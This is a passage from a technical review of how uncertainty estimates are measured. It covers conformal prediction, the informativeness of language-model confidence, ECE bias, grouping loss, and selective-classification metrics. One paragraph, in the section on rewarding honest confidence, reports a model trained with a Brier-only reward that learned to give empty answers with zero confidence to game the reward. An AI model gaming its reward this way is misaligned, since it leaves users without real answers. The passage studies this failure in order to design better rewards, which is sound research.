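| Ordinary conformal prediction | 90.0%, 1.9 classes | 45.8%, 3.5 classes | 95.0%, 1.5 classes |
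| With temperature scaling first | 89.9%, 2.4 classes | 52.6%, 4.2 classes | 93.9%, 1.9 classes |
| With a retrained network | 90.0%, 5.6 classes | 81.0%, 6.7 classes | 91.7%, 5.4 classes |
| Audited conformal prediction | 90.0%, 3.5 classes | 88.8%, 8.3 classes | 89.5%, 2.5 classes |

All four methods met the 90% target on average, but ordinary conformal prediction missed the true class on more than half of the least reliable images. Auditing nearly closed that gap but made the sets larger for every group. Randomly choosing an average of 8.3 of the ten classes would already give 83% coverage, so the audited sets only slightly narrow down what a difficult image shows. Users can still use the size of the sets to identify which images need a human check.

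A second version of the method calibrates separately for groups of images that the audit model scores as more or less reliable. Its prediction sets averaged 2.7 classes overall and 1.7 in the most reliable group, but covered only 80.3% of the least reliable images. Its guarantee applies to the groups as the audit model defines them, so it holds for the truly difficult images only as far as the audit model can identify them.

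With only 200 labelled examples, retraining gave sets with 91.1% coverage that contained 9.1 of the ten classes on average, which is close to the trivial method of returning every class. The first audited version had 90.8% coverage with an average of 3.9 classes, but covered 84.9% of the least reliable images. Predicting whether an existing network is right seems to take far less data than relearning the task. If the population changes again, the labelled examples no longer represent it, and the engineer has to collect new ones to restore the guarantee.

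## Does a language model's confidence stay informative on unfamiliar tasks?

Training can make a language model's confidence much more informative, but part of the gain usually disappears on unfamiliar tasks. On these tasks, confidence tends to reflect how strongly the model favours one answer, so it stays high when the model consistently gives the same wrong answer.

### Three ways to read confidence

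A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. On a multiple-choice question, the *token probability* of the letter it picks is a natural measure of confidence. The measure works less well on an open question, because "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer but have separate probabilities.

*Stated confidence* is a number or phrase that the model writes, such as "80%" or "fairly sure". A tester measures *agreement* by asking the model the same question many times, grouping the answers by meaning, and using the largest group's share as the confidence. If seven of ten answers mean Paris, the confidence is 70%.

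Different readings can have the same calibration but differ in informativeness. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found an expected calibration error (ECE) of 3.6% for stated confidence and 4.3% for agreement, too close to tell apart. But agreement had more than twice the resolution. (The two figures come from partly different sets of questions, so the comparison is rough.)

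Recalibration doesn't fix confidence that poorly separates right answers from wrong ones. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), isotonic regression cut the expected calibration error of four models' stated confidence from 16–27% to at most 3.2%. But stated confidence had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of only 0.53 to 0.60 for distinguishing right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance. The study's other confidence measure had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.75.

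### Good calibration from a fixed number

A model that states 70% confidence on every question of a test and gets 70% right has an ECE of zero, like the forecaster who always gives the base rate. But its AUROC is 0.5, so its confidence doesn't help identify the errors. If it also states 70% on every question of a harder test and gets only 10% right, its ECE there is 60%.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with seven billion parameters by reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for right answers. The trained model stated between 85% and 100% confidence on almost everything. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, it got 91% of the questions right, so its ECE was only 9%. On SimpleQA, which asks for obscure facts, it got 12% right and its ECE was 88%. The AUROC was 0.50 on both, which means the model's confidence was no better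 than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, even where its ECE was low. For this reason, two later papers on stated confidence, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) and *CALIBER* (2026), report AUROC alongside ECE.

### Early models that predicted their own success

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options by letter. For open questions, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true or false and measured the probability it assigned to "true", or P(True). Adding worked examples to the prompt improved the calibration of P(True) but did little to improve its AUROC.

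They also trained models to predict, before answering, whether they would get a question right. For each trivia question in TriviaQA, they sampled 30 answers and used the share that were correct as the target. The table gives the AUROC for separating questions that the 52-billion-parameter model usually gets right from the rest. "Four tasks" means training on all the listed tasks except GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

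| Test task | Trained on trivia only | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Arithmetic | 0.93 | 0.99 |
| Python programming | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| GSM8K | 0.62 | 0.75 |
| LAMBADA (story completion) | 0.61 | 0.85 |

When the model was trained only on trivia, its confidence ranking transferred very well to arithmetic but poorly to the other tasks. Calibration was often poor even where the ranking was good. On arithmetic the Brier score was 0.194, not much better than the 0.25 from always predicting 50%, and training on the task reduced it to 0.042. On LAMBADA the model gave uniformly low predictions.

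GSM8K is the only fair test of unfamiliar material in the right-hand column. On GSM8K, more varied training improved the model's ranking of answers by confidence but changed the model from mostly underconfident to overconfident.

### What post-training does

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a large collection of text, which produces a base model. They then post-train it to follow instructions and hold conversations, often by reinforcement learning. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported that the base version of GPT-4 was highly calibrated on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and that post-training made its calibration significantly worse.

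This pattern continues in newer open-weight models. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. Post-training and the chat format together raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points, but they also raised the average ECE of the token probabilities from 6% to 22%. Most of the increase in ECE came from post-training.

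A higher ECE doesn't imply that a model's confidence is worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Kadavath and colleagues found that a single temperature of 2.5 largely repaired the calibration of a post-trained model on three tests, which suggests that post-training had mainly inflated its confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) similarly reports that the confidence of Qwen3, Gemma 3 and GLM-4 models separated right answers from wrong ones well, but that their ECE was high because their probabilities were too concentrated.

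Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own reply than when it appears in the user's message. The difference averaged 16 percentage points for P(True) and 18 points for stated percentages, so moving the answer into the user's message reduced the ECE, by 10 and 18 points respectively. But the models rated all four options for each question, and three were always wrong. Anything that lowers an overconfident model's ratings will reduce the ECE in such a test, whether or not the model gets better at telling the right option from the others.

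Post-training has the same effect when confidence is measured by agreement. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) tested models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence. Post-training by reinforcement learning broke this calibration, as did chain of thought, where the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

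Their explanation relies on base models being trained to optimise the log score. Suppose a base model is right only 60% of the time on questions where 70% of its answers agree. It could improve its log score by making the favoured answer slightly less likely on all such questions. Training should find this simple improvement, provided the model can predict its answer before it starts writing. With chain of thought it often can't, because the answer depends on reasoning it hasn't yet written. The argument also doesn't apply after post-training by reinforcement learning, which doesn't optimise the log score.

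Nakkiran and colleagues proved one step of this argument in full and only weaker versions of the other two, though the experiments fit the argument's predictions. The argument also applies only to test questions that resemble a reasonably large part of the training text, so it gives no reason to expect good calibration on truly unfamiliar tasks.

### What a model learns from its own results

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, studied what a model learns from training on its own successes and failures. They used ten open-weight models, most with three to nine billion parameters, and three collections of multiple-choice questions: MMLU-Pro (academic subjects), MedMCQA (medicine) and arithmetic problems they generated. Two of the collections had both four-option and ten-option versions, making five datasets in total.

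Whole topics were kept out of training. For example, models trained on MMLU-Pro subjects such as physics and law were tested on history, philosophy and computer science. The held-out arithmetic topic, multiplication by a one-digit number, was much closer to the training problems, which included multiplication by larger numbers.

For each question, they recorded two properties of the model's probabilities over the options. Its accuracy is the probability of the right option. Its consistency measures how concentrated the probabilities are, whichever option they favour:

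$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\ln M}$$

Here H is the entropy and M is the number of options. If a model gives one of four options 97% probability and the others 1% each, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 otherwise.

Yax and colleagues then added a small set of trainable weights to each model, plus a linear readout of its internal signals, and trained both to predict the model's accuracy before it answered. They repeated this five times for each model and dataset. On the held-out topics, the correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04, when the untrained models stated their confidence in words, to 0.73 with the trained readout. Some of this gain may come from replacing words with a direct readout rather than from the training, since both changed at once.

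On held-out medical topics, Qwen3.5-9B's trained confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The model gave high confidence to many questions on which it reliably picked a wrong option. It also never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its actual accuracy was lower on many questions. On held-out arithmetic problems, confidence correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

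To test whether similarity to the training questions explains this, Yax and colleagues evaluated every trained model on all five datasets. The table shows the correlation of confidence with accuracy minus its correlation with consistency, averaged over models. A positive number means confidence follows accuracy more closely than consistency.

| Trained on | Tested on | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Held-out arithmetic | +0.23 |
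| Arithmetic | Academic subjects or medicine | −0.14 |
| Academic subjects or medicine | All five datasets | −0.13 |

They also measured how far each of 38,581 test questions was from the most similar training questions, using a separate network that gives texts with similar meanings similar coordinates. The farther a question was from the training questions, the more the confidence matched consistency rather than accuracy, with a correlation of 0.49. Part of this correlation may reflect the difference between arithmetic and the other subjects.

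The models learned to follow consistency early in training. They learned their accuracy on individual training questions later, and on academic subjects and medicine, what they learned then didn't carry over to the held-out topics. Yax and colleagues compare this later stage to an outside observer who learns from examples which topics a model is good at. That knowledge doesn't apply to topics the observer hasn't seen.

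A network computes its answer probabilities from its final signals, so the readout might have picked up consistency directly from those signals. Yax and colleagues checked this by moving the readout to the middle of the network. The overall correlation with accuracy fell from 0.73 to 0.55, but confidence followed consistency as closely as before on academic subjects and medicine. The closer match to accuracy on arithmetic nearly vanished.

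Consistency is still a useful signal, because a competent model is usually right when its probabilities are concentrated. But anyone who can see the option probabilities can compute consistency without any training, so on unfamiliar topics the training may add little. Consistency also can't reveal a common misconception that the model has learned and repeats every time, and neither can this kind of trained confidence. Disagreement in an ensemble fails in the same way when all the members make the same error.

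The experiments covered only factual questions that the models answered without reasoning, so the result may not hold for larger models that reason before answering.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues trained a model that does reason before answering. They wanted to correct a flaw in the usual reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. They subtracted a Brier penalty for the stated confidence q:

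$$\text{reward} = c - (q - c)^2, \qquad c = 1 \text{ if the answer is right and } 0 \text{ if it is wrong}$$

If an answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence q equals p, and that maximum is $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its probability of being right. An answer with a 60% chance of being right, given with 60% confidence, earns 0.36 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence earns nothing.

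The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier penalty. With the Brier penalty alone, a model that honestly reports 60% confidence earns −0.24 on average, so it does better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, which earns 0. When Damani and colleagues trained a model this way, it soon gave empty or trivial answers with zero confidence. Keeping the correctness term but replacing the Brier penalty with the log score also fails, because an honest report of 60% then earns about −0.07 on average, which is still less than 0.

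They trained one model with each reward on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and tested both on that dataset and six others. The model trained with the usual reward had an AUROC of 0.50 on all seven.

| Test | ECE, usual reward | ECE, Brier penalty added | AUROC, Brier penalty added |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (training task) | 37% | 3% | 0.69 |
| TriviaQA | 38% | 6% | 0.73 |
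| SimpleQA | 88% | 34% | 0.60 |
| CommonsenseQA | 9% | 30% | 0.73 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 60% | 16% | 0.55 |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 61% | 19% | 0.72 |
| GSM8K | 20% | 20% | 0.74 |

Accuracy hardly changed on HotpotQA and rose slightly on average on the other tests. Calibration improved on four of the six unfamiliar tests, stayed the same on GSM8K and got worse on CommonsenseQA, where the new model was underconfident. The model's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better on all six, although the gain on GPQA, which has the hardest science questions, is within the margin of error. The main change on GPQA was that the model stated lower confidence overall.

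On HotpotQA, the token probabilities of the model trained with the usual reward already had an AUROC of 0.72, slightly above the new model's 0.69. The new reward mainly helped there by putting this information into words and calibrating it. On the unfamiliar tests, stated confidence ranked answers better than token probabilities did, with an average AUROC of 0.68 against 0.60.

The transfer was weaker after training on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematics and 0.60 on other subjects. A separate language model, trained to predict whether each answer was right, did better on mathematics (0.78) but fell almost to chance on other subjects (0.55). Similarly, Yax and colleagues found that models learned to judge their accuracy only on questions similar to the training questions.

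When Damani and colleagues first showed the mathematics model 500 examples of written uncertainty analysis, its AUROC on other subjects rose to 0.66, but its accuracy fell to 44%, from 51% without the examples. It often answered non-mathematical questions with a random number. Adding one line of instructions raised the accuracy to 50% and lowered the AUROC to 0.62, so some of the AUROC gain may have come from errors that were easy to spot.

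*EpiCaR* (2026) presents another training method and tests it by training models on mathematics problems, then evaluating them on GSM8K. The ranking of errors improved, but some versions still had a high ECE. This is a less serious problem than poor ranking for a user with some labelled examples of the new task, who can correct it by recalibrating the model.

### The largest models

Most of these results come from small open-weight models. Published figures for the largest commercial models more often cover only calibration. For example, most early models had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions. *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?* (Han, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports significantly lower calibration errors for those two reasoning models than for their predecessors.

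Scale Labs, which publishes results for the exam, computes this calibration error from stated confidence, so the error depends heavily on accuracy. A model whose stated confidence is 80% on every question has a calibration error of 70 points if it gets 10% right, and 10 points if it gets 70% right. Accuracy on the exam has risen steeply since 2025, so calibration errors could have fallen a lot even if confidence identifies wrong answers no better than before.

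Some developers also report how often a model declines to answer, which is a coarse measure of its confidence. Anthropic reports that when answering factual questions from memory, Mythos 5.1 declines less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. A lower threshold for answering would produce this pattern even if the model's ability to tell its right answers from its wrong ones hadn't changed.

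## How should an evaluation separate calibration from informativeness?

An evaluation can separate calibration from informativeness by scoring each model with a proper scoring rule before and after recalibrating it on held-out data. The improvement measures miscalibration. The score after recalibration depends on how informative the predictions are and how unpredictable the outcomes are. Expected calibration error (ECE) alone can't separate the two, since a forecaster who always predicts the base rate has an ECE of zero. The usual estimates of ECE are also unreliable.

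### Why ECE can come out too low or too high

Opposite errors within a group of predictions can cancel and make ECE too low, as Hanada and Futami point out. *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proves that the calibration error measured on grouped predictions never exceeds the true error. It also proves that, for any choice of groups, there is a dataset on which the grouped error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

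They saw the same effect on real data. They recalibrated an ImageNet classifier on 20,000 photographs and measured its calibration on another 25,000. With the usual 15 groups, the calibration error was about 2%. With more groups, it was at least twice as high. (They squared the gaps, averaged them and took the square root, where ECE averages the absolute gaps.)

Sampling noise, by contrast, tends to inflate the estimate. Suppose a perfectly calibrated classifier has about 80% confidence on every example, and a tester sorts 1,000 examples into 15 equal groups. With only about 67 examples in each group, the groups' accuracies will differ from 80% by chance. ECE averages the sizes of these differences and ignores their direction, so they don't cancel, and the measured ECE will be about 3.9%. With 10,000 examples it will be about 1.2%. Using more groups reveals more hidden error but adds noise,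 because each group has fewer examples.

Meteorologists developed a correction for the noise, which Kumar and colleagues analysed. It subtracts the squared gap that chance alone would produce in each group:

$$\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}\left[(\text{acc}_m - \text{conf}_m)^2 - \frac{\text{acc}_m(1-\text{acc}_m)}{n_m - 1}\right]$$

The uncorrected estimate needs a number of test examples proportional to the number of groups, while the corrected one needs a number proportional only to the square root of the number of groups. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) shows that the bias of the uncorrected squared estimate becomes negligible if the number of groups grows more slowly than the number of examples.

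This correction doesn't recover errors that cancel within a group. Kumar and colleagues avoid that problem by changing the model. They fit a smooth recalibration map, divide its outputs into groups, and replace each output with its group's average. The model then produces a limited number of distinct probabilities, so a tester can measure how often predictions with each probability are correct. Coarser probabilities lose some information, but the loss is small if there are many groups.

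### Classes and answers that ECE ignores

ECE also pools all classes, so overconfidence about one class can cancel underconfidence about another. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019) compares ordinary ECE with a version that computes it separately for each class and averages the results. The paper uses both to evaluate histogram binning, which recalibrates a model by replacing each confidence with the accuracy of predictions with similar confidence.

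| Recalibration | CIFAR-10, ordinary ECE | CIFAR-10, class by class | ImageNet, ordinary ECE | ImageNet, class by class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 3.0% | 6.7% | 22.4% |
| One map for all classes | 0.7% | 2.1% | 1.5% | 18.1% |
| A separate map for each class | 1.3% | 1.9% | 8.3% | 15.6% |

On both datasets, the single map has lower ordinary ECE, while separate maps have lower class-by-class ECE. Each method scores better on the measure that groups predictions the same way it does. The class-by-class figures for ImageNet probably contain a lot of sampling noise, because its validation set has only 50 photographs per class. But the ranking of the methods also reverses between the two measures on CIFAR-10, which has 1,000 test images per class.

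Both versions score only the top answer. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a diagnosis system that assigns 50% to a benign tumour, 10% to an aggressive cancer and 40% to a long list of other conditions. The 10% matters a great deal to the patient, but ECE does not count it. Nixon and colleagues propose measures that include every class. But with 1,000 classes, nearly all the probabilities are close to zero, and together they can outweigh the few that matter. One solution is to count only probabilities above a threshold such as 1%.

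### Measuring calibration without groups

Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, estimate calibration error from the improvement that recalibration brings. They divide the test set into five parts, fit a recalibration map g on four of them, and evaluate it on the fifth, repeating this for each part. For a yes/no question, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \operatorname{sign}\big(g(p_i) - p_i\big)\,(y_i - p_i)$$

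The map g only has to move each probability in the right direction. Suppose a model states 80% for cases of which 60% are yes. If g lowers the probability, whether to 75% or to 60%, the sign is −1 and the average is −(0.6 − 0.8) = 0.2, which is the true gap. If g wrongly raises it, the estimate is too low. Since a poor map can only lower the expected estimate, the method gives a lower bound on average, before any negative results are rounded to zero.

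Berta and colleagues tested estimators on simulated labels, for which the true calibration error was known exactly. For each of 176 binary and 168 multiclass classifiers, they fitted a model relating the classifier's predictions to the real labels, then drew new labels from that model.

On the yes/no tasks, most estimators that fit and evaluate on the same examples overestimated calibration error in 69% to 98% of trials, compared with 13% to 34% for versions of the new method. The new method typically recovered 84% of the true error on yes/no tasks and 72% on tasks with more classes, but only 37% and 30%, respectively, when the error was an average of squared gaps. Ordinary ECE with 15 equal-sized groups was about as accurate as the default new method on the yes/no tasks, so the new method's main advantage is for full distributions over many classes. The evidence comes only from tabular data,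 and many of the yes/no classifiers were already well calibrated.

The same method splits the error into overconfidence and underconfidence. Suppose a model gives half its answers 90% confidence and is right on 80% of them, and gives the rest 60% confidence and is right on 70%. Average confidence and accuracy are both 75%, so comparing them misses both errors. The split shows 5 points of overconfidence and 5 points of underconfidence, because each 10-point gap applies to half the answers.

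### The loss that remains after calibration

A model can have no calibration error and still score much worse than the best possible model. Murphy's decomposition combines the score lost to missing distinctions with the score lost to chance. Kull and Flach (2015) separated the two. Let S be the stated probability of yes, C the frequency of yes among all cases given that probability, and Q the true probability for the individual case. For the Brier score,

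$$\mathbb{E}\left[(S-Y)^2\right] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(S-C)^2\right]}_{\text{calibration loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(C-Q)^2\right]}_{\text{grouping loss}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\left[(Q-Y)^2\right]}_{\text{irreducible loss}}$$

Suppose a model gives every case an 80% probability of yes. Half the cases are always yes, and the other half are yes 60% of the time. Overall, 80% are yes, so S and C are both 0.8 and the calibration loss is zero. The true probability differs from 0.8 by 0.2 in both halves, so the grouping loss is 0.2² = 0.04. The irreducible loss is zero in the first half and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 in the second, so it averages 0.12. The Brier score is 0 + 0.04 + 0.12 = 0.16.

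A model that distinguished the two halves would have a Brier score of 0.12. ECE doesn't show that the first model could improve in this way. Accuracy doesn't either, because yes is the best answer in both halves, so the first model already has the highest possible accuracy. Its Brier score of 0.16 doesn't show it either, since 0.16 would be the best possible score if every case had an 80% chance of yes.

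### Finding grouping loss in real networks

We rarely know the true probability of each case, so we usually can't compute the grouping loss directly. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, estimate a lower bound on it by looking for different kinds of input among cases with the same confidence.

One method sorts the test images into 15 groups by confidence. It uses half of the images to train a decision tree on features from the network's last hidden layer, which divides each group into regions where the network is right more or less often. It then measures the accuracy in each region on the other half.

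In the example above, if a tree separated the two halves perfectly, the frequencies would be 100% and 60%, and the estimated loss would be the full 0.04. If a quarter of the cases in each region came from the wrong half, the frequencies would be 90% and 70%, and the estimated loss would be only 0.01. Perez-Lebel and colleagues also subtract differences that arise by chance in small regions or because the cases in each group have slightly different confidences. Without these corrections, the estimate can be far too high.

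They tested 15 ImageNet-trained networks on 30,000 paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of ImageNet classes. They also recalibrated the networks with isotonic regression, using labels from this collection. The table shows four of the networks.

| Network | Accuracy | Calibration loss | After recalibration | Grouping loss, at least | After recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer B-16 | 30.1% | 0.044 | 0.000 | 0.019 | 0.021 |
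| ConvNeXt Tiny | 29.0% | 0.017 | 0.000 | 0.036 | 0.039 |
| Inception | 27.3% | 0.200 | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.009 |
| AlexNet | 12.6% | 0.063 | 0.000 | 0.003 | 0.003 |

Recalibration removed almost all of the calibration loss but none of the grouping loss. After recalibration, ConvNeXt was still strongly overconfident on some kinds of image and underconfident on others with the same stated confidence. Inception had by far the largest calibration loss, but most of its measured problem was easy to fix by recalibrating.

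Perez-Lebel and colleagues found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs. They did find it on corrupted ones, and found more when every image had the same corruption, snow, than when the corruptions were mixed. Similarly, a language network that matched questions to topics had a measured grouping loss of zero on the five topics it had seen in training and 0.015 on five new ones.

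These figures don't rank networks reliably, because each is only a lower bound. The tree can use only the differences that appear in the network's own features, so a weak network such as AlexNet may have a low estimate because its features are poor. A high estimate is more useful, because it shows that the network's features contain a distinction that its confidence doesn't reflect. A correction that uses those features could therefore improve the predictions.

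### Comparing how well confidence finds errors

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) and the risk–coverage curve can both mislead when the methods being compared change the network's answers. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that each method then has its own set of errors to detect, and that a method can raise its AUROC by adding errors that are easy to detect.

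Suppose network A is wrong on 10% of images, with an AUROC of 0.70 for detecting errors. Network B makes the same errors plus an equal number of new ones, and it gives the new errors lower confidence than any of its other answers. The AUROC for the new errors is 1, so B's overall AUROC is about 0.85. Despite B's higher AUROC, users who discard the least confident 10% of its answers still keep all of A's errors.

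Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommended the area under the risk–coverage curve, which also takes accuracy into account. They used it to compare methods from several research fields across many kinds of shift, and plain softmax confidence performed best overall. They also criticised tests that score methods on detecting unfamiliar inputs instead of errors. If a network trained to tell apes from bears correctly classifies an ape of an unfamiliar breed, flagging that image does not prevent an error.

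Two years later, three of the same researchers helped to identify a fault in the recommended measure. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, show that it gives too much weight to errors with high confidence. Sort N answers from most to least confident, and let $e_k$ be the number of errors among the first k. The usual area and the one they propose instead are

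$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{e_k}{k} \qquad\qquad \text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{e_k}{N}$$

The first divides the errors by the number of answers the user accepts, and the second divides them by the number of all answers. With 1,000 answers, a single error adds the following amounts, in thousandths:

| Position of the error, from most confident | Added to AURC | Added to AUGRC |
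|---|---|---|
| 1st | 7.5 | 1.0 |
| 10th | 4.7 | 0.99 |
| 100th | 2.3 | 0.90 |
| 500th | 0.7 | 0.50 |
| 900th | 0.1 | 0.10 |

In AURC, the most confident error counts about eleven times as much as one in the middle, so a few unlucky answers, or a few wrong test labels, can decide a comparison. In AUGRC it counts twice as much. AUGRC is the average share of all cases in which the network is wrong and the user accepts the answer. With an error rate of e and no ties, it works out to approximately

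$$\text{AUGRC} \approx \frac{e^2}{2} + e(1-e)(1-\text{AUROC})$$

This gives 0.032 for network A and 0.044 for network B, so A is better despite its lower AUROC. Traub and colleagues compared 13 ways of computing confidence on six datasets, and the new measure substantially changed the ranking on five of them.

An error rate averaged over all confidence thresholds is useful for developing methods, but a clinic that has decided to send a fifth of its scans to a doctor needs the error rate on the other four fifths, where it will miss the model's confident errors.

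New confidence scores should also be compared with softmax confidence, the simplest one. *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (Kalita and Singh, 2026) tests whether an answer is more trustworthy if it stays the same under small changes to the image, such as a slight rotation or blur. On clean images, this consistency score detected errors less well than softmax confidence in every family of networks. With frozen convolutional networks, its AUROC was 0.057 lower, and it needed 8 to 15 times the computation. An answer usually changes because its score was only slightly above the runner-up's, and softmax confidence already reflects that. Consistency helped on noisy images, but the gain didn't carry over to kinds of shift that were absent from training.

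### Predictions for several cases at once

All these measures score predictions one at a time, so they can't distinguish chance from missing knowledge. Suppose two models each give a coin a 50% probability of heads. The first treats the coin as fair, while the second gives equal probability to the coin being two-headed or two-tailed. Their scores on a single flip are identical, but the first model gives ten heads in a row a probability of 1/1,024 and the second gives it 1/2.

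A joint prediction assigns probabilities to combinations of outcomes. In an ensemble of M networks, the joint probability for two inputs is

$$p(y_1, y_2 \mid x_1, x_2) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} p_m(y_1 \mid x_1)\,p_m(y_2 \mid x_2)$$

Suppose an ensemble has two networks, one that assigns yes a probability of 0.9 on both inputs and one that assigns it 0.1 on both. The ensemble's probability of yes on both inputs is (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41. If both networks assigned 0.5 to yes on each input, it would be 0.25. Both ensembles give each single input an average probability of 0.5, so only the joint score can distinguish which one better describes how knowing one label should change the prediction for the other.

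Osband, Wen and colleagues used joint scores in *The Neural Testbed* (2021), a set of artificial problems with known probabilities. Some popular Bayesian methods predicted single outcomes well but joint outcomes badly. Joint tests are harder to run on real data. Two photographs chosen at random are usually almost unrelated, so the joint probability of their labels is close to the product of the separate probabilities. The tester has to choose related inputs or repeat the same input, but most datasets record only one outcome per input.

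Artificial problems also make grouping loss easy to measure, because the average of $(S-Q)^2$ is exactly the calibration loss plus the grouping loss. In the V-ECE benchmark, however, the new labels depend on an input only through the classifier's prediction, so cases with the same prediction have the same true probability and the grouping loss is zero by construction. That benchmark can test estimates of calibration, but not whether a model misses distinctions between inputs.

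Tests of aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty need similar control over the data. A tester could add label noise to one region of inputs and remove most of the training examples from another. The aleatoric estimate should rise mainly in the first region and the epistemic estimate mainly in the second. If both estimates rise in both regions, they are not measuring separate things. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh compared a wide range of methods on ImageNet in *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024) and found none that separated the two kinds of uncertainty in practice.

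The formula for splitting the uncertainty may be at fault, rather than the networks. Gillis and Trappenberg stress that the method for producing a set of predictions is separate from the measure that summarises them, and that most such methods can be used with any of several measures. A tester who changes both at once can't tell which caused an improvement.

### Intervals for quantities

For regression, coverage and width are both easy to misread on their own, so a tester should add a proper score. A standard one for a 90% interval is

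$$\text{interval score} = \text{width} + 20 \times \text{distance by which the outcome falls outside}$$

The second term is zero if the outcome is inside the interval. The factor is 2/α for an interval that should miss a fraction α of the outcomes. Lower scores are better.

Suppose all the predicted means are correct in the earlier example, where the noise has a standard deviation of 2 for half the inputs and 0.5 for the other half.

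| 90% intervals | Coverage | Average width | Interval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same width everywhere | 90% | 5.13 | 7.02 |
| Matched to the noise | 90% | 4.11 | 5.16 |
| Matched to the noise, but half as wide | 59% | 2.06 | 7.83 |

Coverage doesn't distinguish the first two sets of intervals, and the third set, which is the narrowest, has the worst score. But the third set contains more information than the first because its widths follow the noise. Doubling those widths gives the second set, while no single multiplier can improve the first set that much. Comparing the sets without recalibration would hide this, because the constant intervals of the first set score better than the third.

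The same question arises in *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks*, which compares models that predict Curie temperatures. The paper defines calibration error as the average gap between stated and observed coverage over many coverage levels.

| Model | Average error | Calibration error | Average predicted spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 79 K | 0.099 | 159 K |
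| Random forest | 76 K | 0.254 | 45 K |
| Neural network with dropout | 96 K | 0.039 | 123 K |

The paper calls the neural network the strongest option for reliable uncertainty because it had the best calibration and narrower intervals than the Gaussian process. That is true of the models' raw outputs, but the random forest had the smallest errors, and its uncertainty was the best at identifying large errors. When the researchers discarded the predictions with the highest stated uncertainty, the error of the remaining predictions fell most steeply for the random forest.

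The random forest's poor calibration is also unsurprising, because its spread reflects only disagreement among its members, not measurement noise, so its intervals should be too narrow. Adding a noise term and fitting one multiplier on held-out data might well make the forest the best of the three. Computing a proper score after recalibration would test this.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee useful uncertainty estimates either. In a second comparison, on two properties of neodymium magnets, Gaussian processes explained 93% and 97% of the variation, more than any other model. But discarding their most uncertain predictions raised the error of the rest, so users would have done better to ignore the uncertainty estimates.

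As with conformal prediction sets, good average coverage can hide failures on particular kinds of cases. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification Techniques in Deep Learning*, Bench, Pfeffer and colleagues (2025) compared eight uncertainty methods on predictions of blood pressure and an irregular heart rhythm from wearable pulse sensor signals. No method was best on every measure. They recommend checking reliability in small groups, both among predictions with similar uncertainty and among patients with similar characteristics. Good coverage across the whole population gives little reassurance to a doctor who has only one or two readings from a patient.

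### A test procedure

The following steps apply to both classification and regression.

1. Decide what the labels mean and how people will use the predictions. A probability that a tumour is malignant needs different test labels from a prediction of what most doctors would say. The intended use also determines which errors matter and how many cases a person can check.

2. Divide the data into training, recalibration and test sets, and keep related examples together. The neodymium dataset contains about 300 materials, each measured at five temperatures. If the same material appears in both the training and the test set, the test is much easier than predicting a new material.

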